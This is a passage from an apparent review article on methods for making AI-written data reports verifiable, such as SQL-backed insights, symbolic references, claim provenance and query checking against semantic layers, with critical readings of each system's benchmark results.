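Satyrn computes only what a blueprint lists, so it can miss an interesting pattern that nobody thought to include. In *Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation*, Lin, Liu and Tang (2026) try to avoid this with ComInsight, a system that computes many simple results and then combines the useful ones.

ComInsight first sorts columns into measures (such as revenue), categories (such as region) and times. It then fills in SQL templates with every sensible combination of columns for eight kinds of analysis: maximum, minimum, average, sum, count, grouping, correlation and trend. Each result becomes a record called an atomic insight, which contains the query, the result it returned and a one-sentence description. Statistical rules and a small trained model then discard about 85% of these insights as uninteresting.

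The next stage groups related atomic insights, such as those that give the same measure for two regions. A language model then writes a composite insight from each group. In the paper's retail example, one query shows that East China leads in revenue, another that North China has similar customer satisfaction, and a third that 38% of North China's deliveries are late, compared with 12% in East China. The composite insight combines these findings and adds that the delays probably limit North China's revenue. A second model call scores each composite on whether it adds anything to its parts, and GPT-5.5 writes the report from the findings that remain.

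The stored queries let a reader check the 38% and the 12%, but not the explanation. ComInsight records whether a joint query validates a composite insight or only separate queries for its parts do. In the second case, every number in the sentence has a query attached, but a language model still wrote the connection between the parts.

ComInsight scored much higher than plain GPT-5.5 on T2R-bench, the collection of report requests on industrial tables. Numerical accuracy rose by 26.5 points, coverage of the expected key points rose from 49.8 to 73.7, and the average of the three T2R-bench scores rose from 64.6 to 83.5. The third score, general quality, must therefore have risen by only about 6 points. Lin and colleagues tuned their filters on 150 of the 457 tables and excluded those from the test.

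The gains varied more on DDR-Bench, which measures how many facts from a prepared list a system discovers in a database. ComInsight beat Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 14.3% on hospital data but by 2.2% on company filings. On a third collection, accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 42.9%.

One of the paper's ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time, should show how much of the T2R-bench gain came from the stored queries alone. In this test, GPT-5.5 is given the atomic insights and asked to join them into a report without composing anything larger. The average score is 64.61.

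But 64.61 is also the score of plain GPT-5.5 without any part of ComInsight, probably because the paper used the plain GPT-5.5 result for both rows. Otherwise, a list of correct, computed facts made no difference to the score, to two decimal places, which is very hard to believe given how much difference computed facts made in the Satyrn test. The paper also describes plain GPT-5.5's score on another benchmark, InsightBench, as the result of "simple linguistic concatenation", which suggests that it treated the two conditions as the same. If both rows do show the plain GPT-5.5 result, nobody has measured the effect of the atomic insights by themselves, and the 26.5 points are the combined effect of computing facts, selecting them, composing them and making several extra model calls.

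The other ablations suggest that selection matters a great deal. The average fell to 71.3 without the model that scores composite insights and to 76.8 without causal composites, even though both versions still took their facts from executed SQL. The second drop doesn't show that the causal claims were supported, because T2R-bench gives higher quality scores to reports that offer causes.

A report took about 102 seconds on average. Computing the facts, which meant listing the possible analyses and running the SQL, took 14 of those seconds, while composing the insights took 53.

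### Limiting comparisons and showing the arithmetic

A correct calculation can still compare the wrong things. Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiNarrate*, address this problem in reports on COVID-19 projections. Their data come from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combines the forecasts of several research teams under different assumptions about vaccination. Round 19 of the project had five scenarios. Scenario A assumed no new vaccination, and the other four varied who would get a vaccine and when:

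| | Usual timing | Early timing |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk groups only | B | C |
| All eligible groups | D | E |

If a report compares scenarios B and E, and E has fewer deaths, a reader can't tell whether wider eligibility or earlier timing made the difference. EpiNarrate therefore has a comparison grammar, a set of rules for which comparisons are allowed. A report may compare two scenarios that differ in exactly one respect, such as B and C, which differ only in timing. It may compare the baseline A with a group of scenarios that have something in common, such as B and C. It may also compare two groups that match in everything except the factor of interest, such as B and C against D and E.

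A language model identifies the factors from the written scenario descriptions, and a program then lists the allowed comparisons and calculates the percentage changes. When the model writes the summary, it must put a block of working before each bullet point. The block has four lines. ROWS names the comparisons used, VALUES copies their figures, CALC shows any arithmetic, and CHECK confirms that every number in the bullet appears in the lines above. The system removes these blocks from the finished report and saves them as a log.

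The table below shows the share of numerical claims that a model judge verified in three rounds of the project, and how well the reports covered the findings in the experts' summaries. Coverage runs from 0 to 1, with half credit for partial matches. EpiNarrate used Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model. The plan-then-write baseline used the same model but planned the content without a grammar.

| System | Round 17 | Round 18 | Round 19 | Coverage (rounds 17, 18, 19) |
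|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiNarrate | 100% of 26 | 89% of 34 | 100% of 30 | 0.62, 0.44, 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5, given a sample of the data | 100% of 15 | 88% of 28 | 100% of 13 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.35 |
| Plan-then-write | 20% of 5 | 20% of 5 | 0% of 6 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.33 |

GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as EpiNarrate, but it made fewer numerical claims and covered fewer of the experts' findings. So the grammar's clearest benefit for a strong model seems to be coverage. An ablation supports this, since removing the structured factors behind the grammar left EpiNarrate's numbers correct but reduced its coverage in round 19 from 0.78 to 0.28.

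The accuracy figures are less reliable than the coverage figures, because the judge could verify a number by finding it in EpiNarrate's own log, and the other systems had no such log. Datta and colleagues call the measure approximate.

This check can miss errors like one in the published summary for round 19, which says that moving from high-risk groups with usual timing to all ages with early timing is projected to increase deaths by 2.6%. That sentence compares B with E, which the grammar does not allow. It also contradicts the next bullet point, where wider eligibility and earlier timing each reduce deaths by at least 2%.

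The number probably comes from a different comparison. According to the same summary, vaccinating high-risk groups reduces deaths by 16.6% and vaccinating all ages reduces them by 18.7%, which leaves 83.4% and 81.3% of the baseline deaths. Deaths would therefore be 2.6% higher with only high-risk groups vaccinated than with all ages vaccinated (83.4 / 81.3 = 1.026). The model seems to have attached a correctly computed figure to the wrong change. The figure was in the log, the CHECK line reported no problem, and the judge passed the bullet.

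The judge did catch some errors of this type. Another summary gave a strategy's reduction in deaths as "6.6% to 8.4%". The three underlying values were reductions of 6.6% and 8.4% and an increase of 0.4%, so the range left out the increase.

Showing the arithmetic appears to help. When Datta and colleagues removed the blocks of working, the model made 46 numerical claims instead of 30, and the judge verified only 70% of them. That is about 32 verified claims and 14 unverified ones, so the model made more claims but almost no additional verified ones. Part of the drop in the verification rate may be artificial, because removing the blocks also removed the log that the judge used to trace derived figures.

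### Fixed plans or model-written queries

Satyrn's queries come from fixed plans, while Code Interpreter's came from the model. The main advantage of fixed plans is that the same request always produces the same queries. An analyst can review a plan once and rely on it in every later report. A mistake in a plan will repeat in every report that uses it, but it only has to be corrected once. When a model writes new queries each time, last month's correct query is only weak evidence that this month's is correct.

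Fixed plans are narrow, however, because every new database needs a ring and every new type of report needs a blueprint. For example, none of Satyrn's three report types can explain why South's sales fell in the fourth quarter. The closest one would give the size of the fall and compare it with the average change. An agent that writes its own queries could also break the sales down by product or customer, if the data allow it.

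An agent with that freedom may still analyze the data too narrowly. Lin, Liu and Tang argue that an agent which discovers early that East China has the highest revenue tends to keep querying East China, and may never open the customer survey or the delivery records. They cite a failure analysis of DDR-Bench in which 58% of errors came from exploring too little rather than from mistakes in individual steps. ComInsight's exhaustive list avoids this problem, but only within its eight kinds of analysis. A measure with its own formula, such as the share of customers who buy again within 90 days, fits none of them unless someone first prepares a column for it.

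Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Table-to-Multimodal Report Generation*, object to fixed pipelines for another reason. If a system draws a chart before it has understood the data, the later text has to fit the chart. Their system, MCTS-Report, instead drafts a report many times along different routes. For each draft, a language model writes SQL queries to check the numerical claims, and a claim passes if it is within 1% of the query result. The share of claims that pass counts towards the draft's score, and the search spends more effort on routes that have scored well. Because the queries run after each draft is written, they help choose between drafts rather than supply the facts for them.

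In a manual review, 24.6% of MCTS-Report's reports contained numerical hallucinations (wrong or invented numbers), compared with 38.5% for the best baseline, DeepSeek-R1 with the ability to run code. This comparison is doubtful because *MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026) gives the same 38.5% for a random sample of 200 reports, without limiting it to DeepSeek-R1. The two papers also share a lead author, and many of their scores are identical even though they describe different measures. For instance, DeepSeek-R1's 59.4 is a numerical accuracy score in one paper and an average of numerical accuracy and coverage in the other.

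Lin and Tang also found that letting a model write code gave only a small advantage. DeepSeek-R1 with code scored 68.9 out of 100 overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generated charts without that setup, scored 66.8. These scores include chart design and novelty, so they are a weak measure of unsupported claims. The evidence on recent model-written queries is otherwise mixed. DataSTORM's queries passed a small manual check, while some of those in *GROUND* ran without an error but measured the wrong thing.

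For a weekly report with the same measures each time, fixed plans seem clearly better, because the labelling soon saves more time than it takes and nobody needs novel queries. For a question that comes up once, writing a blueprint would take longer than checking the model's queries by hand. Many organisations have both kinds of work. They can let a model explore first, have an analyst review the useful queries, and save those as templates for later reports.

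## Fetch evidence while writing and link each claim to it

A system that runs all its queries before writing has to predict which figures the text will need. When the text needs a comparison that nobody computed, the model may write an unsupported one, as Mistral-7B did when it wrongly placed Lake County's poverty rate above the average. Some newer systems let the model pause while writing to request the missing evidence. Others make the model insert a reference wherever a number belongs, so that software can fill in the value and readers can trace it.

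### Drawing charts before or after the text

*DATANARRATIVE* (Islam, Laskar and colleagues, 2024) produces the text of a data story before its charts. One language model writes notes on the tables, then an outline, then the story. After each step, a second model checks the draft against the tables and requests corrections. The finished story contains written specifications for charts, such as the chart type and the values on each axis, and a program then draws the charts from these.

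Two annotators compared 100 stories GPT-4o wrote in this way with stories it wrote from a single prompt. They preferred the DataNarrative version for factual correctness in 75% of cases and the single-prompt version in 11%. The critic seems to help, because a model judge preferred the complete system to a version without the critic by 73% to 22%. But the extra steps don't help every model. With Llama 3 8B in both roles, the judge preferred the single-prompt stories by 55% to 42%.

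The critic checks figures by reading the tables without running code, so it can miss errors. One finished story gave a figure as 42% when the table had 59%. It also dated the peak of Republican enthusiasm to October 2010, but the peak in the table was in September 2018.

DeepAnalyze instead analyses the data and draws the charts before writing a report around them. *A2P-Vis* (Gan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pipeline. It draws charts, discards the poor ones, and has a model write five to seven candidate insights about each remaining chart, then keeps the best three for each chart. Every insight must contain an observation from the chart, a plausible reason for it, and a "so what", such as a next step or a prediction.

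Only the observation describes something the chart can show. Like the T2R-bench prompt, the template therefore encourages made-up causes, even when the chart is correct. Gan and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

The writer also can't request another chart if it finds something unexpected, such as South's fall in the last quarter, because the charts are all drawn before the writing starts.

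### Pausing to request evidence

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvidFuse*, let the writer order charts as it goes. Their system has two parts, a writer and an analysis agent, and works as follows:

1. The analysis agent explores the tables from five to eight angles and writes an overview of the data.
2. The writer uses the overview and the user's request to plan an outline, and then starts the report.
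3. When the writer needs evidence for its next claim, it describes the chart it wants between a pair of tags. The closing tag stops it from generating more text.
4. The analysis agent turns the description into a specification, which lists the tables, the chart type, the data points and the labels. A model writes code to draw the chart, the code runs, and another model looks at the image and suggests improvements.
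5. The agent writes a caption that answers the request, and the system adds the chart and caption to the text that the writer can see.
6. The writer continues from there until it makes another request or finishes the report.

After writing "Growth differed between the regions" about the sales table, the writer might request a line chart of quarterly sales. The chart would show South slipping from 97 to 95, so the next sentence could mention the fall. A system that writes the text before making the chart might write that both regions grew every quarter, and then print a chart that contradicts it.

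To test EvidFuse, Lin and colleagues collected 60 published reports, 20 each from Tableau Public, Our World in Data and USAFacts. They gave four systems the data tables behind each report and used its title as the request. Human evaluators and a model judge then ranked the four results from 1 (best) to 4 on six criteria. One criterion was whether the chart supports the text beside it. These are the human evaluators' average ranks on that criterion, with the larger of two sets of models:

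| Source of the data | Single prompt | DataNarrative | DeepAnalyze | EvidFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tableau Public | 2.23 | 2.70 | 4.00 | 1.07 |
| Our World in Data | 2.40 | 2.60 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| USAFacts | 2.37 | 2.70 | 3.87 | 1.07 |

The evaluators almost always ranked EvidFuse first. However, the test measured only their preferences, not the number of false claims. A system can rank first with several false claims per report if the other three have more. A sentence that agrees with a wrong chart can also rank well, because the criterion compares the text with the chart, not the data.

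The systems compared also differed in more than the order of work. DeepAnalyze wrote its reports with its own model, so its last place may have little to do with drawing charts first. EvidFuse wrote the longest reports, and the model judge's instructions for rating informativeness explicitly favoured a high word count. With the smaller model on the Tableau data, EvidFuse's reports averaged 4,071 tokens, compared with 1,154 for a single prompt.

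To isolate the effect of pausing, Lin and colleagues ran a separate test in which the writer finished the whole text before the agent drew any charts. The rank for text–chart consistency on the Tableau data worsened from 1.8 to 2.4. But 11 of the 18 rows in this results table have the same numbers, under different column headings, as rows in the table that compares EvidFuse with DataNarrative and DeepAnalyze. At least one of the tables is probably wrong, so the benefit of pausing is still unmeasured.

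The idea seems sound anyway, since a model can hardly describe a result correctly if it hasn't seen it. But on the Tableau data, EvidFuse needed about 42 model calls and 16 minutes per report, compared with 4 calls and two and a half minutes for a single prompt.

### Charts are weaker evidence than query results

If a query returns 226, the writer can copy the number, but if it gets a picture of a bar, it may have to estimate the bar's height. Many of the articles that Islam and colleagues used to build their collection contained charts without the underlying data, so they had Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision turn the images back into tables. In a check of 100 charts, it got 77% of the tables right. Newer models are surely better at this, but a data report doesn't need this step, because the program that drew the chart already has the exact values.

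A correct chart can also mislead. If a bar chart of the company's total sales starts its vertical axis at 190 instead of zero, the bar for the fourth quarter (226) is 3.6 times as tall as the bar for the first (200), although sales rose by only 13%. A model that relies on the bar heights might write that sales more than tripled.

The chart may also contain the wrong data. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,482 tasks based on scientific papers, company filings and market reports. For each task, a model must find the source values in the documents, calculate the values to plot, and draw the chart. *DEEPCHART* scores each stage separately, from 0 to 1. The first two scores compare the model's numbers with reference numbers and fall when values are missing or wrong. The third is the share of yes/no questions about the finished chart that a model judge marks as passed.

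| Average over eight models | Source values | Calculated values | Finished chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market reports, as page images | 0.149 | 0.276 | 0.447 |
| Company filings, relevant tables only | 0.385 | 0.249 | 0.421 |
| Scientific papers, relevant data only | 0.691 | 0.236 | not averaged |

On the market reports, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.743 for its finished charts but only 0.197 for source values and 0.453 for calculated values. So charts that looked acceptable often came with numbers that did not match the reference.

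The scores measure different things, so the gap between them isn't an error rate and doesn't show that most of these charts were false. The calculated values for the market reports also scored higher than the source values they depend on, which suggests that models often used correct source values without listing them all. The market reports averaged 218 pages, which makes the task much harder than plotting a clean table. The result for scientific papers may be the most relevant to data reports, because the models found most of the source values but still made mistakes in the calculation.

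A chart built from the wrong rows can look good, so inspecting the image can't reveal this kind of error. EvidFuse has a model inspect each chart and suggest improvements, but this inspection concerns visual quality. It would be safer to give the writer the plotted values and the query along with the image. DataSTORM goes further and cites SQL queries as the evidence for its sentences, which gives later checks an exact result to compare with.

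### Letting software fill in the numbers

A model given the right result can still miscopy a digit or take a number from the wrong row. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, a method that prevents copying errors. The model receives data in which every value has a named field. Where a value belongs in the text, the model writes the field's name in curly braces, and a program then replaces the name with the value.

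Suppose that a query on the sales table has produced three named results: q1_total is 200, q4_total is 226, and growth_pct is 13. The model writes:

`Total sales rose {growth_pct}% from Q1 to Q4, reaching {q4_total}.`

The program turns this into "Total sales rose 13% from Q1 to Q4, reaching 226." The model did not write either figure, and the software keeps track of where each one came from, so it can show the source when a reader points at the number. Rerunning the query also updates the sentence when the data is corrected. If South's Q1 sales turn out to be 90, the Q1 total becomes 210 and the 13% becomes 7.6%.

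The model can still choose the wrong field, but this was rare in 20 basketball summaries in which three of the researchers checked every reference. With GPT-3.5, 99.8% of the references pointed to the right field, and with GPT-4, 99.5% did. Links were much less accurate when the researchers added them to finished text by searching it for values from the table. Only 35% and 46% of those links were correct, because a number such as 30 can appear in many cells.

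References can also contain arithmetic. One summary gave a team's half-time score by adding the fields for the first two quarters. The program does the addition, but the model chooses the formula and can choose the wrong one. For the sales table, it could divide the increase of 26 by 226 instead of 200. The report would then give the growth as 11.5%, and the link to the evidence would still work.

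Most of the drawbacks appeared with the weaker model. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about company finances without examples, 94% of its ordinary answers were acceptable, but only 66% of those with references were. For GPT-4, the shares were 94% and 88%. The program also could not fill in some references, which left the word "undefined" in 4% of the basketball summaries in one setting. This failure is fairly harmless because readers can spot it much more easily than a wrong number.

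*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a related method in which the model writes the number and software checks it. Every available fact has a record with an identifier, measure, place, year, value and unit. In the paper's example, the record gives GDP growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.7%. If the model writes 5.7 and tags it with the record's identifier, the software marks the number as verified. It also verifies a tagged 6 if the rules allow rounding to a whole number. A number without a tag gets no mark, even if it is correct.

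This default is useful because readers can see which numbers nobody has checked. The rounding rule needs care; if it allows whole numbers everywhere, a rise of 0.6% can appear as 1% and still carry the mark.

### A genuine source for the wrong statistic

Neither method can determine whether the linked record is the right one for the sentence. The results of Google's DataGemma project show how much this matters. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected language models to Data Commons, Google's large collection of public statistics. In their first method, they trained two Gemma models to write a question next to each statistic in an answer. Software turned the question into a query and displayed the retrieved figure beside the model's own, with a footnote to the source.

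They tested this on 101 requests:

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics compared | 366 | 114 |
| Model's own figure correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Retrieved figure correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Both figures wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

Retrieval helped enormously, but about four in ten of the retrieved figures were still inaccurate. These were real statistics from real sources, but the most common problem was that Data Commons returned a related statistic, often because it did not have the exact one. Similarly, if a data report's query leaves out a filter, the claim will be wrong even though its link works.

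Only 23% to 24% of the models' questions got any answer from Data Commons. That share should be higher for a report on a company's own database, because the questions and the data usually come from the same place.

In the second method, the software retrieved whole tables before Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the answer. Nearly 99% of the figures in the answers matched the tables. Without the tables, Gemini made far fewer numerical claims, and only 39% of them were accurate. The inferences Gemini drew from the retrieved figures, such as comparisons between places, were less reliable. Only 72% were correct in one version of the system and 76% in the other. Some of the incorrect inferences left out a country that belonged in a top five. Others had no support in the data, such as the inference that a median age of 35 indicates many young professionals and families.

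The project team did most of these evaluations itself, and only 24% to 29% of the answers used statistics from the tables. Even so, the gap between 99% and roughly 75% is large, and copying the numbers more accurately could not close it, because almost all the copied numbers were already correct.

### Words that stay unbound

The same gap appears within single sentences. Take "Total sales surged 13% because the spring campaign worked." A reference can supply the 13, but the rest of the sentence makes claims as well:

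| Words | What could tie them to the data |
|---|---|
| 13% | A reference to the computed growth |
| Total sales | The query's filters, which must include both regions |
| surged | A written rule for how large a rise must be |
| because the spring campaign worked | Nothing in the sales table |

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a correct reference may still be wrong. For example, a model could write "South grew" and then insert the field for North's growth. The program would print "South grew 9%" with a valid link to North's result, although South actually grew 19%.

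Software can easily check direction words such as "rose" and "fell" by comparing them with the sign of the linked result. This check is essential if a report updates itself, because next quarter's version may otherwise contain a phrase like "sales rose −2%".

Words that describe size need a definition. Ana, a 1983 stock-market program, had a rule for when it could write "mixed", and a company could reserve "surged" for growth above 10%. Without such a rule, the word may no longer fit after the number changes. When the correction to South's sales reduces the growth to 7.6%, the number updates automatically but "surged" stays.

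Causal words can't be linked to evidence in this way. A query on campaign spending, if the company keeps such data, would show only that the campaign took place.

A system could at least show the difference by underlining only the words that software has tied to a result. Most of this sentence would then have no underline.

### Keeping evidence attached through later edits

Reports often pass through several models after the first draft. In A2P-Vis, separate agents write the sections, add transitions, summarise the findings and revise the text. Each agent can change a claim without looking at the data again.

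Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much claims change in such a chain. They passed claims that the available Wikipedia evidence neither confirms nor contradicts through five small language models, one claim at a time. Each model had to write a concise summary for the next without receiving new evidence. In a second condition, each model also received a record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to pass it on. Another model judged whether the final claim still meant the same as the original.

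| After five stages | Text only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Same model at every stage: meaning unchanged | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models: meaning unchanged | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Five different models: original claim contradicted | 20.7% | 2.1% |

The large improvement may come partly from the record's format rather than its provenance information. The record has a separate field for the claim, so a model can copy it, while a model that writes a free-text summary will tend to rephrase it. Cao and Dou didn't test the format and the provenance information separately. They also used single sentences and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so a strong model editing a report may well change less.

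The record also left unsupported claims unchanged. It labelled them as unsupported, which is useful only if a later step acts on the label.

Some models damaged the record itself. In the chain of different models, Mistral 7B returned a complete record only 65% of the time. Having software carry the record would be safer. With symbolic references, the system can leave `{growth_pct}` in the draft through every revision and insert the value, 13, at the end. An editing model can then change the words around the reference but has no digits to alter, and a program can easily detect a missing reference.

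### Whether readers use the links

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses produced by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The participants could see the assistant's explanation, its code, the original data and the intermediate tables. Of their 52 checks, 39 involved an analysis with an error. In one task, the user had asked how many items bought in November were returned, and the assistant had counted units instead of distinct products.

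In 41 of the 52 checks, people started with the assistant's description of its steps. They usually turned to the data only after something looked wrong. One participant noticed that the "Nivea Men" brand was missing from a list of the best-rated Nivea products, then filtered the original table to confirm it. Another saw "Jurassic World" in a list of Bollywood films and went back to question how the assistant had handled the data.

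Starting with the explanation is risky because a description of a wrong analysis can sound reasonable. One participant was at first suspicious of an incorrect result table, but decided that it "looked more or less correct" after comparing the explanation and code with the data. Another used the assistant's explanation to work out what the answer should be, then accepted the answer because it matched.

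Gu and colleagues recorded a possible problem in 34 checks, so they recorded none for at least five of the 39 faulty analyses. The participants had just completed a practice task with a deliberate error, so they knew to be careful, and an ordinary reader would probably miss more.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested links more directly by asking 60 people to find errors in basketball summaries, some of which had links from the numbers to the table. They created each error by replacing a correct reference with another whose value differed by no more than two. People found the errors equally often with and without links, but with links they took 20% less time, felt 5% more confident in their answers, and rated the task 14% easier.

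The time saved is valuable for anyone who checks reports regularly, but the extra confidence is less welcome because accuracy didn't improve. Somewhat surprisingly, the links didn't help people find more errors, even though a link from a swapped number should lead to the wrong cell. Perhaps people checked whether the number in the text matched the highlighted number, which it always did, and paid less attention to the row and column.

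*DATATALES* (Sultanum and Srinivasan, 2023) describes a tool that writes text about a chart and highlights the relevant parts of the chart when a user points at a sentence. One generated sentence claimed that Florida had more residents over 80 than California, and highlighting the two states made the mistake obvious. Eleven professionals tried the tool and often used the highlights to look for errors. But the passages they most liked to reuse contained trends, conclusions and outside context, which some of them called "the why's", and highlighting parts of a chart can't confirm an explanation of the data.

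All these participants had a reason to check, and those in the basketball study earned a bonus for correct answers. Someone who reads a sales report on the way to a meeting has no such incentive, and none of these studies measured how often a reader like that would open a link.

In the DataGemma evaluation, Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed answers side by side to people who knew nothing about the project. These readers preferred the answers with retrieved statistics and footnotes to those of the original models in 62% of cases for the smaller model and 76% for the larger one, even though only about 58% of the retrieved figures were correct. The researchers suspect that people simply like answers with statistics. The test can't separate this from the effect of the footnotes, but it suggests that an answer can become more appealing without being reliable.

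Visible links therefore seem to make checking faster for people who already intend to check, but there is little evidence that they persuade anyone else to start. The information a link shows probably matters too. The link for the 13% claim should open the two quarterly totals, the regions they include and the formula. A reader can then notice a missing region or a wrong quarter, which they couldn't do from a tick beside the number.

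## Check the query, then check the sentence

A sentence can report its query result correctly and still be wrong. Suppose that the sales table of the two regions counts every unit ordered, and that customers later cancelled 9 of South's 95 units in the fourth quarter but nothing else:

| | Q1 | Q4 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 131 | 9.2% |
| South, all orders | 80 | 95 | 18.8% |
| South, without cancelled orders | 80 | 86 | 7.5% |

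In a query that includes all orders, South's growth is about twice North's, so the report's claim that South grew faster matches the query result. But if the company doesn't count cancelled orders as sales, then South grew more slowly than North and the claim is wrong. The query should then have excluded cancelled orders, but nothing in its result shows that.

A program can check faithfulness by comparing the sentence with the result, without knowing anything about the business. Whether the query is correct depends on what the company means by "sales", and the result doesn't include that definition. It makes sense to check the query first, because a sentence that matches the result of a wrong query will look verified when it isn't.

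### Errors that remain after a sentence check

DataSTORM, the system that Liu and colleagues tested on conflict and protest data, checks its queries for consistency and its sentences for support. A planner writes the questions, and an executor tries out SQL queries and returns the result of the last one. Over several rounds the system also forms a thesis for the report, which most of the evidence it later collected supported. It then writes the report in five stages:

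1. A model outlines the report and assigns evidence to each section.
2. It drafts each section from that evidence.
3. It splits the draft at the citations and flags any claim that the cited source doesn't adequately support.
4. It revises each section to deal with the flagged claims.
5. It combines the sections and polishes the text.

In the audit of 50 numerical claims from finished reports, one of the researchers inspected the query, the result table and the relevant rows for each claim:

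| | Correct | Unsure | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number matches the cited result | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| The query answers its question | 94% | 6% | 0% |

The audited reports had already gone through the sentence check. No later stage checks the sentences again, so the unfaithful 10% either got past this check or entered during the revision or the final polish. Liu and colleagues didn't audit any reports written without the check, so nobody knows how many errors it removed. The same model, GPT-5.1, drafted, checked and polished the text. An ordinary program that looks up each number in the cited table would probably catch some of the remaining errors with very little computation.

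The result for the queries is encouraging, but fifty claims are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. Labellers may also have missed errors, because they can notice a missing filter only if they know it should be there. For example, a labeller who had never heard of the cancelled orders would approve the query that returns 95 for South's fourth-quarter sales.

### Queries that define the same thing differently

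The audit looked at each claim separately, so it couldn't reveal inconsistencies between queries. In the conflict database, four columns can name the groups involved in an event: two for the main actors and two for groups associated with them. One query about protesters might search only the main columns, while another searches all four. Either choice is defensible, but the two counts aren't comparable, and a report that compares them may describe a difference that comes only from the filters.

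DataSTORM has a query consistency module to prevent this. After the executor answers a round of questions, a model compares the new queries with one another and with stored queries from earlier rounds. It writes a follow-up request wherever the definitions differ, and the executor runs the corrected query. The module doesn't change the stored queries, so a poor definition from an early round could become the standard for later rounds.

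Liu and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-5 group queries in the same report that concerned the same concept, then judge whether each group used equivalent filters. The score is the share of groups that did, averaged over six dimensions. On ten topics, the module raised the score from 0.406 to 0.549.

| Dimension | Without module | With module | Example of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
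| Base population | 0.25 | 0.68 | Events in Sudan, or events in every country |
| Type of event | 0.36 | 0.53 | "Political violence" defined by different columns |
| Actor | 0.10 | 0.25 | The Fano militia as a main actor only, or also as an associated group |
| Quantity | 0.45 | 0.50 | Number of events, or number of deaths |
| Place | 0.45 | 0.50 | The region Amhara, with or without the country Ethiopia |
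| Period | 0.83 | 0.83 | From April 2023 with no end date, or only to the end of 2024 |

About half of the improvement comes from the base population, where a mismatch can be serious. Even with the module, only a quarter of the groups that concerned an actor were consistent.

Some of these conflicts hardly matter, so the low scores don't mean that nearly half the numbers were wrong. The database ends on 2 January 2025, so leaving out the end date adds only two days of events. Adding "Ethiopia" to "Amhara" changes nothing unless another country has a region of that name. Running both versions of each query and reporting how often the result changed would have been more informative.

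Consistency also can't correct a mistake that all the queries share. If every query in a sales report includes cancelled orders, the module has nothing to flag.

### Checking queries against written definitions

To detect the missing filter, a checker needs a definition of sales that excludes cancelled orders. Companies can keep such definitions in a semantic layer, a written set of rules for how to compute each business measure. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, tested an agent called QueryProof that uses a semantic layer to decide whether to answer a question and whether to accept a query. It works as follows:

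1. A program looks up the business terms in the question. If "revenue" matches two defined measures, the agent asks the user which one they mean. If the database has nothing that matches a term, the agent declines to answer.
2. A language model with 7 billion parameters writes the SQL.
3. Before the query runs, a program rejects it if it would change the data, uses an unknown or retired column, or joins tables in a forbidden way.
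4. The query runs on a connection that can only read data.
5. A program then checks that the query applied the required filters and the right period, and that the result isn't empty or impossible.

The fifth step would catch the cancelled orders if someone had written the exclusion into the definition. Otherwise, the checks before and after execution would both miss the error, because they use the same semantic layer.

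Lee measured how often the checks reject good queries and how often they pass bad answers. The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. An earlier version had rejected some correct queries because one rule barred queries from using two tables together unless the tables were directly linked. Lee fixed that rule, which partly explains why there were no rejections.

During development, 14 of the 86 answers that passed the checks were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed on a separate validation set. The model could usually write queries for simple totals but often failed when a question required several joins. Checking the filters doesn't necessarily reveal such a mistake. For example, a query can have every filter it needs and still count a repair order once for each of its line items.

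On the final test of 80 questions, QueryProof returned 37 answers. All 24 of its answers to answerable questions were correct. In the other 13 cases, it gave a number when it should have declined the question or asked the user to clarify it. So 35% of its answers were wrong, compared with 75% for a 32-billion-parameter model that received only the question and a direct prompt. The 75% includes 16 queries that failed to run.

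QueryProof achieved this accuracy while leaving 16 of the 40 answerable questions unanswered. On the 32 ordinary questions, each system got half right. QueryProof did better overall because it correctly answered eight questions about data whose columns had changed, and rightly declined or asked about 11 others.

The test can't show how much of this came from the checks, because the larger model had no semantic layer. Lee also designed the databases, rules and questions alone. Shortly before the test, Lee found phrases in the agent's vocabulary that could only have come from the test questions. Lee removed them, but their presence makes the result less convincing.

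Declining to answer may matter more in a report than in a chat. When a person asks an ambiguous question, the agent can ask what they mean. A report generator writes its own questions, often because an outline requires a figure, and there may be nobody to ask. Letting the model choose a definition seems risky. When Lee tried this, the model correctly answered a few questions that the agent had needlessly asked to have clarified, but it gave four times as many wrong answers to questions that were truly ambiguous. A safer report would print both figures with their definitions, or leave the section out.

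### Turning a finished sentence back into a query

Many reports don't include their queries, so anyone checking one has to work out which query each sentence implies. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) introduced AggChecker, a tool that does this automatically and marks doubtful numbers in the text, much as a spell checker marks words.

In one AggChecker example, an article about suspended American football players states that the database contains four lifetime bans, three for repeated substance abuse and one for gambling. To check the "one", AggChecker builds candidate queries from columns and values that resemble the words in the text. A query that counts all suspensions for gambling returns 5, but it returns 1 when restricted to indefinite suspensions.

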